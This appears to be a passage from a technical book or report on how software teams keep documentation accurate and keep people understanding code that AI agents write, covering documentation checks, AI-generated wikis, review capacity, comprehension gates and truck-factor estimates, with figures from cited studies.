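Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 33,097 pull requests by agents. Of those that changed code, 37% also changed documentation, which here includes instruction files and the agents' own notes. The other 63% aren't all failures, because many code changes leave the existing documentation accurate.

Gao and Chen also looked at which documents agents opened in 557 recorded sessions. When agents consulted a document, it was an instruction file or an agent's own notes 57% of the time and a reference page about 2% of the time. An agent that never opens a reference page is unlikely to notice errors in it. The recordings included no case of an agent checking code against a document, but they would not include comparisons made in the model's reasoning.

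Reviewers do some of the work of keeping documentation accurate. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 214 agent pull requests that needed revision during review, and 62 of them (29%) needed changes to documentation. In one, the installation page still had a section on optional dependencies that should have been removed when the code changed. Some of the 62 may have needed only a typo fixed, and the share could be lower now because agents have improved since.

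### Four checks on the retry limit

Suppose the reference page reads "`charge` retries a failed card three times". A team could use four kinds of check to find out that this is no longer true.

Many programming languages have tools that run the examples in a document and compare the results with the text. In Python, the page could include this one, with the waiting skipped:

```python
>>> bank = FakeBank(["try again"] * 10)
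>>> charge(order, bank)
'try again'
>>> bank.attempts
4
```

The code now makes six attempts, so the tool reports an expected value of 4 and an actual value of 6. Like the test for decision 12, the example needs a bank that keeps failing. An agent could also change the 4 to 6 without updating the sentence above it.

The page can also link to the function it describes. A simple link checker would detect that `charge` had been renamed, but not that a number inside it had changed. Links are more useful for copying values. If the code stores the limit under a name such as `MAX_RETRIES`, the software that builds the documentation can insert the current value, and the page will show five without anyone editing it.

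A merge rule follows the same links from the code back to the pages. When a pull request changes `charge`, the rule lists every page that links to it and blocks the merge until someone has edited each page or confirmed that it is still correct. The rule applies to trivial changes as well as important ones, and if it interrupts people too often, they will start confirming pages without reading them.

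Finally, an agent can read each page beside the code and report contradictions. *DocPrism* (2025) describes a tool that does this for several programming languages, highlighting the conflicting passages and explaining the conflict. However, *CASCADE* (2026) calls language models "notoriously unreliable" at the task. Its method also generates and runs tests, because some mismatches appear only when the code runs. If the documentation says "three retries", for example, a test based on it would expect four attempts and fail when the code made six.

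Some tools check for outdated comments when code changes. *CCISolver* (2025) looks for comments that a change has made false, before the developer commits the change. In one of its examples, a developer renamed a parameter from "instant" to "partial" but left the old name in the comment. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (2025) also works from the code change. Checking this early helps because the person who knows the reason for the change is still there to ask.

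The checks do much better on the reference page than on the operating instructions:

| Check | Reference page: "retries a failed card three times" | Operating instructions: "still pending after four hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Example that runs as a test | Catches it if the example uses a bank that keeps failing | Misses it, as there is nothing to run |
| Link checker | Misses it | Misses it |
| Merge rule | Catches it if the page links to `charge` | Catches it only if someone thought to add the link |
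| Audit by an agent | Probably catches it | Catches it only if the agent works out that five retries take five hours |

A team could use runnable examples and a merge rule for payments, and a weekly audit for everything else. The operating instructions would be easier to check if their author had included the reasoning: "three retries an hour apart, plus an hour to be safe".

None of these checks can show whether the documentation or the code is wrong. If the bank had not raised its limit, six attempts would exceed it, and the mistake would be in the code rather than the page. As with an outdated instruction file, the agent should stop and ask.

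### How AI-generated guides are made

Some products use AI to write all of a codebase's documentation and rewrite it as the code changes. Google launched one of them, Code Wiki, for public repositories in November 2025. *Introducing Code Wiki* (Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) says the tool scans the full codebase and regenerates the documentation after each change, links each section to the relevant code, draws diagrams, and answers questions in a chat. The announcement says the era of "manual, outdated documentation" is over but gives no accuracy figures.

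DeepWiki, from Cognition, summarizes each module of a repository, with diagrams and links to the main files. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) notes that DeepWiki's internal process isn't public, so researchers can judge only the output.

A published research system shows how such a guide can be made. De Luca, Santilli and colleagues (2026), in *CIAO*, describe four steps:

1. A tool joins the source files into one long text, adds a list of the folders, and removes the comments.
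2. CIAO prepares a prompt for each of eight sections, such as the system overview, the components and deployment. Each prompt contains general rules, instructions for that section and the whole text from step 1.
3. GPT-5 writes the eight sections in parallel.
4. CIAO joins the sections and turns the diagram descriptions into images.

The process takes a few minutes and costs little. But one section is supposed to explain the reasons for the design, and step 1 has already removed any reasons that developers wrote in comments. In the payment service, those would include the bank's limit, so GPT-5 would have to guess.

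*A-SAW* (2026) mentions a tool that patches the existing documentation when the code changes, rather than regenerating all of it. People can review a short patch more easily than a whole new guide.

### How accurate the guides are

De Luca and colleagues asked 22 developers, mostly researchers, to each rate the guide that CIAO wrote for a repository they had worked on. Nineteen agreed that the section on components matched the code. The system overview and the description of outside systems were among the weakest parts, although a newcomer is likely to read them first. Only 11 developers said they would use the guide as a reliable reference.

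These are opinions from people who already knew the systems, not counts of errors. *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) tested documentation on a larger scale. Three models wrote documents for 1,000 repositories, and GPT-6 Luna scored them from 1 to 5. Clarity averaged between 3.9 and 4.1, but correctness only between 2.1 and 3.0. The judge's scores are uncalibrated, and the models worked from a map of how the parts depend on each other rather than the full source code, which probably made the documents less accurate. Still, all three models scored higher for clarity than for correctness, so readers can't treat clear writing as a sign that a page is right.

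Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, tested DeepWiki itself. They took features from the history of 12 well-known projects and gave two language models extracts from different kinds of documentation. The models had to judge whether a project had a feature, name the files that contained it, and fill in missing details. These are averages of the published results:

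| Documentation | Is the feature there? (guessing gives 50%) | Finding the right files (score out of 100) | Missing details filled in exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 30.3 | 18.4% |
| DeepWiki | 54.1% | 47.8 | 24.4% |
| Written by people | 57.6% | 64.3 | 26.2% |
| RepoAgent, the best generator | 64.9% | 68.3 | 28.1% |

DeepWiki came last of the four generators in the study and did worse than documentation written by people. The test may be a little unfair to DeepWiki, because short extracts suit RepoAgent's function-by-function documentation better than a guide that people browse. But even with RepoAgent's documentation, the models got fewer than three in ten details exactly right.

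Models did better with every kind of documentation tested than with none, but the models without documentation couldn't see the code either. In another test, an agent that could search the code solved 25 of 57 real problems without documentation and 30 with RepoAgent's. With DeepWiki's it solved 27, only two more than without documentation, which could easily be luck.

Complaints from maintainers are consistent with this. In the forum thread *AI-Generated Documentation(Deepwiki) + Julia*, a software package author says DeepWiki's general description is okay but "the details" are really wrong. *Important Consideration*, a thread on the OpenWrt router software forum, lists reported errors in configuration options and warns that maintainers may not know a page about their project exists. People with no complaint have less reason to post, so the threads can't show how common the errors are.

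A generated guide can also describe faulty code accurately. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) tested OpenWiki, another generator, on a program that did the opposite of what the task required. OpenWiki documented that behavior, and an agent that relied on the documentation reproduced the fault. Similarly, if an agent deleted the retry limit by mistake, a regenerated page would describe a service that retries until the bank gives a final answer. The old page would have contradicted the code, which might have helped someone find the mistake.

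### Whether the guides help people understand

No published study appears to have tested whether people understand a system better after reading DeepWiki or Google's Code Wiki. The closest comparison is a pilot in *CodeWiki* (2025), which describes an unrelated academic tool. Three people compared CodeWiki's guides with DeepWiki's for three repositories and preferred CodeWiki's in seven of nine cases, but the pilot did not test what they had learned.

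*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) includes a small reader study of generated text about single functions. Its tool, Documentary, checks a description by having a model rewrite the function from it. If the new function behaves differently, the tool revises the description and tries again. It produced a good enough description for 53.4% of 238 functions, compared with 34% when the model had only one try. The model was small, so a current model would probably do better.

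Eleven people then used either the original descriptions or Documentary's to understand and change unfamiliar functions. They rated Documentary's as more helpful for understanding, 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.6, but took 6.5 minutes per task with either kind. A study this small could have missed a modest time saving, but the ratings alone are weak evidence of better understanding. They also don't show how helpful a whole guide would be, since most of the difficulty in a large system is understanding how its parts fit together.

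Broader evidence has similar limits. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) covers 31 papers on how AI helps people understand code, including by generating documentation. Twenty-five of the papers used lab studies, and the review calls for research on a wider range of developers over longer periods.

### Whether a generated page is better than none

Storey warns teams to "resist the automation of understanding". If AI writes the explanations as well as the code, a team can have complete documentation that nobody has thought through, which makes cognitive debt harder to notice. Storey (2026), in *signs but lost*, adds that even perfect documentation wouldn't be enough, because people build understanding by working with a system. In Naur's story, group B had thorough documents and still overlooked what was in them.

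The essay *Code wikis are documentation theater as a service* goes further and says these wikis harm documentation. It concedes that they have become popular because developers have a real need.

The best argument for generated pages is that often nobody would have written them otherwise. If nobody was going to describe the sales report, generating a page about it doesn't deprive anyone of the understanding they would have gained by writing one. Someone who just wants to know which file handles refunds doesn't need a theory of the program. For these readers, an accurate generated page is clearly better than nothing, provided they can check it against the code it links to.

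This argument is much weaker for payments. Some people on the team have to be able to explain the payment rules anyway, so having them write the explanation adds less work than it seems, and it shows whether they can. If they can't, a generated page would hide that, because the documentation would look complete whether or not anyone had read it.

Teams can reasonably let AI write what people look up, such as lists of files and settings, and have people write the rules and reasons for the parts they must understand. Each generated page should be labeled as generated and show the version of the code it describes. Where the code gives no reason for a choice, the AI should mark the reason as missing instead of guessing, as in A-SAW's process.

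### Cognitive Tours

Storey proposes that people write the explanations and AI look for outdated ones. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presented a prototype in November 2026. Developers map what matters in a system, such as a user's need, a decision, a file or an open question. They write a short explanation of each item and link related items. A tour then takes a colleague through some of the items in order, with comments on how they connect.

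Storey and colleagues tried a similar idea about 20 years ago, but keeping the maps up to date was too much work. The new version uses four skills for Claude Code. Two look for explanations that no longer match the code, and two suggest recent work to add. None of them can change the map. They ask the developer questions, such as why a change was necessary, and draft an explanation only on request, after prompting the developer to write one.

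Storey used the tool while building it. In one evening of AI-assisted work, Storey made more than 20 commits and recorded none of the changes on the map. Among other things, the commits gave each student team in a course its own site and database. The next day, one of the skills compared the recent commits with the map. The first item on its list was the decision to use separate databases, which contradicted decision record 007. That record was still marked "Accepted", so a colleague who joined that day would have learned the opposite of what the code did.

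This is one user's experience with their own tool. Storey didn't compare it with working without the tool, and doesn't report how often the skills missed a problem or raised a false alarm. Storey calls the tool a design proposition and plans to compare explanations written by people, by AI and by both. The idea that writing a tour improves the author's understanding is still a hypothesis. Claude Code also helped write some of the text in the demonstration tours, so even a committed user may find it hard to do all the writing by hand.

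Storey found the recording tedious but says it helped with returning to the project some weeks later. Storey also put off answering the skill's questions for some days, and record 007 stayed wrong in the meantime. A team that uses an audit like this should decide who acts on the findings and how soon.

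## Reviewing changes so that people learn the system

Explanations like Storey's maps have to catch up with changes already in the code, whereas review happens before the team merges a change. Someone other than the author usually reads the pull request. That reader may catch faults that the author and the tests missed, and also learns how that part of the system works.

Review used to pass the author's understanding on to a colleague. If an agent wrote the code, the reviewer may be the first person to study it and can ask only the agent about a puzzling line. An AI reviewer can catch some of the faults, but if it is the only reviewer, nobody on the team learns from the review.

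### How much code a team can read

Suppose five engineers each spend an hour a day on review and get through 200 lines in that hour:

5 engineers × 1 hour × 200 lines = 1,000 lines a day

If their agents produce 6,000 lines a day, the team reads a sixth of them. All of these figures are assumptions, including the reading rate, which is slower than the 500 lines an hour assumed earlier because a reviewer also has to work out what a change could break. Even at 500 lines an hour, the team would read 2,500 lines, or 42%. Reading everything at the slower rate would take each engineer six hours a day.

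This counts only one reader per line. If the person who directed the agent hasn't read the code, it needs two readers for two people to understand it, so the same five hours cover only 500 lines.

### What has happened to human review

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 of the company's pull requests, up to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

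| Share of pull requests that received | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but there was much more to review, and their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Together, the shares and the growth in volume imply that about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review.

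The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But many faults don't lead to a revert, and the revert rate doesn't show whether anyone understands the code that stayed. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and a target based on the number of merges.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in public AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate on pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% on the others. The rate would have fallen to about 35% if reviewers had written the same number of comments while the code grew that much, so they seem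 to have spread roughly the same effort over more code.

Reviewers still looked at about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. They looked at fewer than 30% of the pull requests from accounts that automatically submit very large numbers of them, down from about 50% in 2024. In repositories that were active throughout, that share fell less, to about 40%.

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports larger changes. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Average pull-request size rose by 51.3%, and median time in review rose by 441.5%, to more than five times as long. Merges that neither a person nor an AI had reviewed rose by 31.3%. That is a relative increase, and Faros doesn't give the starting level. If 10% of merges went unreviewed when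 AI use was lowest, for example, about 13% would when it was highest.

Faros' *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) suggests that reviewers can't keep pace, not that anyone decided to skip review. This fits the other two studies, but Faros sells a remedy and published only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use.

Faros's incident figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports 243% more incidents per pull request, but only 58% more incidents a month and 16% more merged pull requests per developer. If team sizes were stable, the last two figures would imply about 36% more incidents per pull request. The measures may come from different groups of companies.

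### A procedure for reviewing one change

A team that can't read everything needs a way to check people's understanding without relying on an approval button. The five steps below combine practices that developers recommend, but nobody has tested them as a set.

1. **Split the change** into parts that a person can review in one sitting.
2. **State the purpose.** The author, meaning the person who directed the agent, writes it in their own words.
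3. **Predict a result.** The reviewer picks an input that nobody has run, and the author writes down what will happen before running it.
4. **Name what could break**, including in other systems.
5. **Merge the change, or rewrite it more simply** if the author can't explain it.

Suppose an agent has changed the payment service to try a customer's second card when the first fails. The service makes up to three retries per card, and the bank allows five attempts per card per day. The pull request has 900 lines, but 840 of them only rename things. The author moves those into a separate pull request, which tests and an AI reviewer can check. The author then writes the purpose: "A customer with two saved cards shouldn't lose an order because one bank has a fault."

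This is the main part of the remaining code:

```python
def charge_any(order, cards, bank):
    for attempt in range(2):
        for card in cards:
            if charge(order, card, bank) == "paid":
                return "paid"
    return "failed"
```

The agent's two tests pass. In one, the charge to the first card succeeds. In the other, the first card is declined and the charge to the second succeeds. The reviewer asks what happens when charges to a customer's first card keep returning "try again" and the second card has expired. The author predicts four attempts on the first card and one on the second.

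The service actually makes eight attempts because the outer loop goes through both cards twice. Eight attempts would break the bank's limit. The test for decision 12 still passes because it checks `charge` on its own.

A wrong prediction can mean that the author misunderstood the code or that the code is wrong. Here the code is wrong, and deleting the outer loop fixes it and shortens the function.

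The author also has to think about the warehouse, which holds the goods for only four hours. If both cards keep returning "try again", the charge now takes six hours.

How strict a review is can depend on which of the three levels of understanding the code requires. For the internal sales report, the author states the purpose of the change, and tests and an AI reviewer cover the rest of the review. For product search, the author also names what could break and predicts how the search will behave, but doesn't have to read every line. For payments, the author and a second person read every line and complete all five steps.

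The team can check in advance whether it has time for this. If 10% of the assumed 6,000 lines affect payments and similar parts, two people have to read 600 lines each. That takes the team six hours a day, but it has only five. It would have to find another hour or let its agents change those parts less often.

### What practitioners recommend

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, gathered advice like this from 76 sources, 58 of them articles by practitioners. Many of the proposals concern the time before a merge:

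- Require a comprehension gate, for example by having an agent quiz developers and block their changes until they can explain them.
- Keep changes small enough to review. One developer's rule is never to generate more than they can review in a sitting.
- Leave repetitive, low-risk work to AI, and keep people closely involved in areas such as payments, login and deleting data.

Others are meant to rebuild understanding afterward. They include pair programming, rotating reviewers, walkthroughs and regular sessions on changes that AI mostly wrote.

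The review collects these practices but does not test them. Tavantzis and colleagues chose not to count how many sources recommend each one, because bloggers don't represent developers in general. The sources also aren't fully independent, because many respond to Storey's post of February 2026. Storey also co-wrote the review. The review is useful as a list of things to try, but widespread agreement among its sources is weak evidence that the practices work.

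### A trial of required explanations

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested a comprehension gate with 78 novice programmers. They had up to 90 minutes to build a web application that students use to choose courses. One group worked without AI, one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and one used it with the gate.

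The gate blocked AI-written code until the participant had explained it. GPT-4o graded each explanation from 1 to 5. Passing required at least a 3, which meant explaining why the code worked, not just what it did. Participants who failed received guiding questions and tried again. Explanations took 2.4 attempts on average.

Sankaranarayanan then removed access to the AI and added a bug to each application. The application no longer waited for the database to confirm a course, so the course could appear on the screen and then vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

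| Group | Average building time | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| AI without a gate | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with a gate | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 (62%) |

Both AI groups built applications that worked about equally well. The gate's advantage was 38 percentage points. Because the groups were small, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 points, but even 14 would matter.

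The study's design probably favored the gate, though, because the gate's standard question was "How does it handle state updates?" and the planted fault was in a state update. Of the gated participants who repaired the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. A team can't know in advance which question will matter, so a general gate would probably help less.

The gated group also spent 16 minutes longer on the application, and Sankaranarayanan concedes that slowing down may itself have helped. Participants took the test right after coding, and none had professional experience with the framework. Experienced developers might need the gate less, or find better ways around it.

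Other evidence is indirect. In the game experiment, students who reviewed their agent's edits understood more, but they had also known more to begin with. In Sankaranarayanan's ungated group, the six who repaired the fault had asked the AI for an average of 4.2 explanations, compared with 0.4 for the others. The six may have been more curious or more skilled. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. The experiment supports asking authors to explain their changes to somebody, but it didn't test code review.

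### Pairing, walkthroughs and simpler code

Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues suggest several forms of pairing. Two developers might retype a complicated generated algorithm while discussing it, or a person might type code as an agent suggests it. Retyping is slow, so it makes sense only for short, important code such as the retry logic.

Reading in pairs can take less working time than it seems. If two people have to understand a payment change anyway, an hour together takes as much working time as an hour each alone, and they can question each other as they go. The risk is that one person does the thinking while the other just agrees. They can reduce it by taking turns predicting what the next function does before the other person reads it aloud.

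A walkthrough can reach the whole team. A colleague who reviewed the change would be a better person to lead it than the author. If the reviewer can explain `charge_any` and answer questions, at least one person besides the author understands it. If the reviewer gets stuck, the author can help, and the team learns which explanation is missing. The review recommends walkthroughs but has no measurements of their effect or of the effect of pairing.

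Asking the agent for less code also saves reading time. You might tell it to make the smallest change that meets the purpose and to leave unrelated code alone. Faros recommends including limits on pull-request size in agents' instructions. It is best to ask for less code before merging because, according to one of the review's sources, unnecessary complexity is much harder to recognize once the code is in place.

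Shortening code can make it less safe. An agent asked to simplify `charge` might remove the retry limit, so the author should rerun the tests and repeat the prediction after any rewrite. Shorter code still gives people less to read, although length made no detectable difference to agents in the CodeThread experiment.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Some companies have reportedly tightened approval after failures. Amazon is the best-known case, but it disputes much of the reporting.

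In December 2025, a service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was disrupted. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times linked this to an AI agent, while Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting up access permissions. Amazon added "mandatory peer review for production access", but The Stack notes that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer.

Amazon's shopping site had outages in March 2026. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements are false, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code.

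The Financial Times viewed two versions of an internal Amazon document about the incidents. According to Fortune, the earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. This shows that somebody at Amazon suspected a link, but not that they were right.

Amazon says that in the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause unrelated to AI, and says its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. A senior engineer might have spotted the bad advice, but correcting the wiki would have removed the source of the error.

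A sign-off rule like the one reported would also put the work on the people with the least time. If one senior engineer had to approve all 6,000 lines in the earlier example, reading them would take 30 hours a day. The engineer would have to approve most of the lines unread, but the record would still show a senior engineer's approval on every change.

### Whether gates are worth the time they take

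Many developers postpone understanding on purpose. One participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." These developers may feel that a gate uses up the time the agent saved.

In Sankaranarayanan's trial, AI cut the average building time by 40 minutes, and the gate added back 16. The group without AI mostly ran out of time before finishing, so the true saving from AI was larger. The gate made AI-assisted work take 34% longer, but if a team used it only for payments, and payments were 10% of the work, the team's work as a whole would take about 3% longer.

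Faros objects to stricter review for a different reason. It argues that companies should give agents better context and automatic checks so that fewer mistakes reach reviewers, and should require human review only for riskier code. This is sensible advice for catching faults, but even if no change contained a mistake, people would still have to study the payment service to learn how it works.

The more serious problem is that gates can become a formality. Of the gated participants in the trial, 72% initially called the gate annoying or an obstacle. Of the explanations the gate rejected, 62% only repeated the request or the names in the code. At work, a developer could paste in an explanation written by an agent. A prediction is harder to fake in front of a colleague who has just chosen the input, though a busy colleague may stop choosing difficult inputs.

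People also need to be able to admit that they don't understand something. Tavantzis and colleagues advise treating a missing explanation as a gap to close before merging, and warn against using comprehension scores to judge individuals. If a manager rewards people for the number of pull requests they merge, they still have a reason to rush the explanation.

Spot checks can show whether a gate still works. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for leading AI companies, in which independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible at short notice, without letting them use AI to produce their answers. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they understood it. No company has yet piloted these audits, but a smaller team could ask a colleague from another team to question its members about their work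 in a similar way.

The number of audits depends on how common the problem is. If a share *f* of changes would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of payment changes would fail an audit, nine random audits have a 92% chance of finding at least one failure, and 17 have a 99% chance. If only 5% would fail, the team would need 45 audits for a 90% chance. Random audits are therefore a practical way to find out whether a gate is failing for many changes, but a team worried about a few dangerous changes should select those for audit instead of relying on a random sample.

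## Finding out who still understands the system

Auditing one change shows whether somebody can explain it. A manager also needs to know which parts of the system still have an expert, and how many would lose theirs if someone resigned. Researchers have usually estimated this from the repository's history, assuming that people understand the code they wrote.

### Estimating knowledge from authorship

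Degree of authorship is a score for how well a developer probably knows a file. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it with weights that earlier researchers had derived from experiments:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

- FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise.
- DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it.
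- AC is the number of changes everyone else has made.

A developer counts as an expert on a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

Suppose Ana merges a new file under her own name and never touches it again, while Ben keeps improving it. If the merge counts as one change, Ana starts with a score of 4.555. After Ben makes ten changes, she has 3.785 and he has 4.711. Her score is 80% of his, so she still counts as an expert. She loses that status after his twelfth change. Her scores would be the same if an agent had written the file and she had never read it.

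The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave more than half of a system's files without an expert. Avelino and colleagues estimate it in five steps:

1. List the source files, leaving out documentation and code copied from other projects.
2. Combine the different names and email addresses that one person has used.
3. Work out who the experts on each file are.
4. If fewer than half of the files have an expert, stop. The truck factor is the number of people removed so far.
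5. Otherwise, remove the person who is an expert on the most files and go back to step 4.

In a system of ten files, suppose Ana is the only expert on five, Ben on three and Chen on two. Removing Ana leaves exactly half the files with an expert, so the procedure continues. Removing Ben as well leaves only two files with an expert, which is less than half, so the truck factor is two people.

Now suppose an agent wrote four of Ana's files and she merged them without reading them. Those four have no expert even before anyone leaves. Ana knows only one file, Ben three and Chen two. If Ben alone leaves, seven of the ten files have no expert, so the true truck factor is one. The software would still report two, because the repository's history would look the same.

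### How far to trust a truck factor

Of 133 popular projects on GitHub, 65% had a truck factor of one or two. Linux had the highest, at 57. Avelino and colleagues then asked the projects' developers about the results. In 84% of the clear answers, developers at least partly agreed that the study had identified their main developers, but only 53% at least partly agreed that losing those people would cause trouble. Most of those who disagreed expected somebody else to take over.

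Some developers also objected that the method treats trivial and vital files alike, and that it gives too much credit to whoever created a file. One said even the original author has to approach old code with "essentially fresh eyes".

The truck factor can depend heavily on which files are included. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included its thousands of short installation recipes, and 2 when they excluded them.

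Counting one person's accounts as separate developers causes another error. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026) measured how many of about 190 million projects had one developer who made at least half of the commits. The share rose from 90% to 96% once each person's accounts were combined. The "developer" with the most commits in the data was dependabot, an automated updating tool with 114.7 million. A truck factor program that doesn't exclude automated accounts could also list a coding agent as the team's leading expert.

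### What projects lose when people leave

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhou and colleagues studied Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. They counted a file as abandoned when people who had left were the last to edit at least 90% of its lines. In an average quarter, 209 of Avaya's files became abandoned. In the worst 5% of quarters, the estimated average was 797. They had only eight quarters of data from Avaya, so the second figure comes from a curve fitted to very few points.

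The developers who took over abandoned files were often experienced colleagues. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (Wilson, 2021), a review of the same study, reports that 81% of them at Avaya had at least a year's experience, compared with 54% at Chrome. A company that hires a replacement may therefore still need its remaining experts to look after the files.

In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects. In seven of them, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more. Some of those files probably worked and needed no changes.

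*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examines whether projects recover after losing everyone in their truck factor. Of 1,932 popular projects, 315 (16%) had suffered this loss, and 128 of those (41%) recovered, usually because one new person took over. In about half of the recoveries, all the new leading developers had contributed to the project before the previous ones left. More than half of the new leaders who explained their motives were already using the software.

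The study treated a year without commits as a departure, although 18% of leading developers had come back after a longer gap. *Myth* (2024) cites a smaller study in which every core developer took at least one break. A company can also hire someone, which most volunteer projects can't do.

A company can lose access to an expert's knowledge even while the expert still works there. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies. One described colleagues who had moved to another project and were so busy that "we cannot even ask them questions".

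None of these studies covered code written by agents. If Ana merged four agent-written files without reading them and later resigned, an authorship measure would show the loss of understanding as a result of her departure, even though it happened the day she merged them.

### How generated code changes the estimates

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) simulated what happens if developers get less credit for generated code. They found source files that linked to a shared ChatGPT conversation. On average, 39% of the code in the matching changes was an exact copy of ChatGPT's. They then assumed that AI had helped with 10% to 50% of each developer's files in 24 well-known projects, and removed 39% of the lines credited to the developer in those files.

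This gave 120 truck factors, five for each project. Of these, 86 fell, typically by two people, one rose, and 33 stayed the same. With half the files affected, the truck factor of Microsoft's code editor VS Code fell from 18 to 16, while that of Facebook's React stayed at six.

The changes are small partly because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of lines added, so removing 39% of them lowers a typical score by only about 0.11. Creating the file adds 0.36, and the simulation left that credit in place. Someone who merged an agent's new file without reading it would also keep that credit. The study also assumes, without testing this, that people understand copied code less well.

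The choice of formula affects the truck factor far more than the simulated AI use does. The web framework Rails had a truck factor of nine in the 2016 study, but 455 with Cury and Avelino's formula before they removed any lines. Rails changed in the years between, but probably not enough to explain a fiftyfold rise. A team can use one method to track its own trend, but shouldn't read much into the number itself.

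### Whether authorship measures are now invalid

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, goes further and argues that AI has made this class of measures invalid. They all depend on people understanding what they wrote, but someone who merges an agent's code may understand all of it, some of it or none, and the version history looks the same in each case. Wheeler says no reweighting can fix this, even if it accounts for how thoroughly people reviewed the code or how long they worked with it.

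The first part of the argument is convincing for code that people merge without much study, but the claim about reweighting goes too far. Review and interaction data contain information that the authorship record lacks, though Wheeler treats them as just another version of it. A commit doesn't show how long Ben had a file open or what he asked about it. Wheeler concedes that a 2014 study found signs of knowledge in interaction data that authorship data had missed.

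A record can also be useful without being conclusive. Suppose 60% of people who discuss a change during review can explain it a month later, compared with 20% of those who approve it within a minute. If the real figures were anything like these invented ones, a team with time to check only ten changes should start with the quick approvals.

The game experiment weakly supports this, since the students who reviewed their agent's changes file by file knew the code better. But no study here has checked whether review records show who can explain an agent's code months later. The records would also become less reliable if managers rewarded people for them, since anyone can leave a file open or add a comment.

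Review data could change which person a team worries about losing. Chen ranks last of the three by authorship, but suppose Chen studied Ana's four unread files while reviewing them. Chen would then know six of the ten files, so losing Chen alone would leave more than half without an expert.

Wheeler predicts that, among systems with a lot of AI-written code, those with a healthy truck factor but a bad score on a direct measure of understanding will have more trouble with new kinds of incident, such as longer repairs and more failed first fixes. If they don't, that could prove the argument wrong. The paper has no new data, and Wheeler says nobody can run the full test until someone builds a measure of understanding for whole systems and teams.

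Researchers could already compare truck factors with repair times. But Wheeler cites no study of how well the truck factor predicted repair times before AI agents were in use, so if it predicts them poorly now, that wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

For now, these records are more useful for finding gaps than for confirming knowledge. If an agent wrote a file and nobody has edited, reviewed or opened it since, almost certainly nobody is an expert on it. But someone still has to ask Ana whether she understands a file, even if the records list her name.

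### Testing people directly

Wheeler's suggestions for direct evidence include predicting behavior, finding where a change belongs and explaining a decision. Repairing a planted fault is another option. For the payment service, with its limit of three retries, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behavior | A card keeps returning "try again". What happens? | Four attempts over three hours, then an email to the customer |
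| Find where a change belongs | The bank has raised its limit and we want five retries. What has to change? | The charge function, its test, the warehouse's four-hour hold and the operating instructions |
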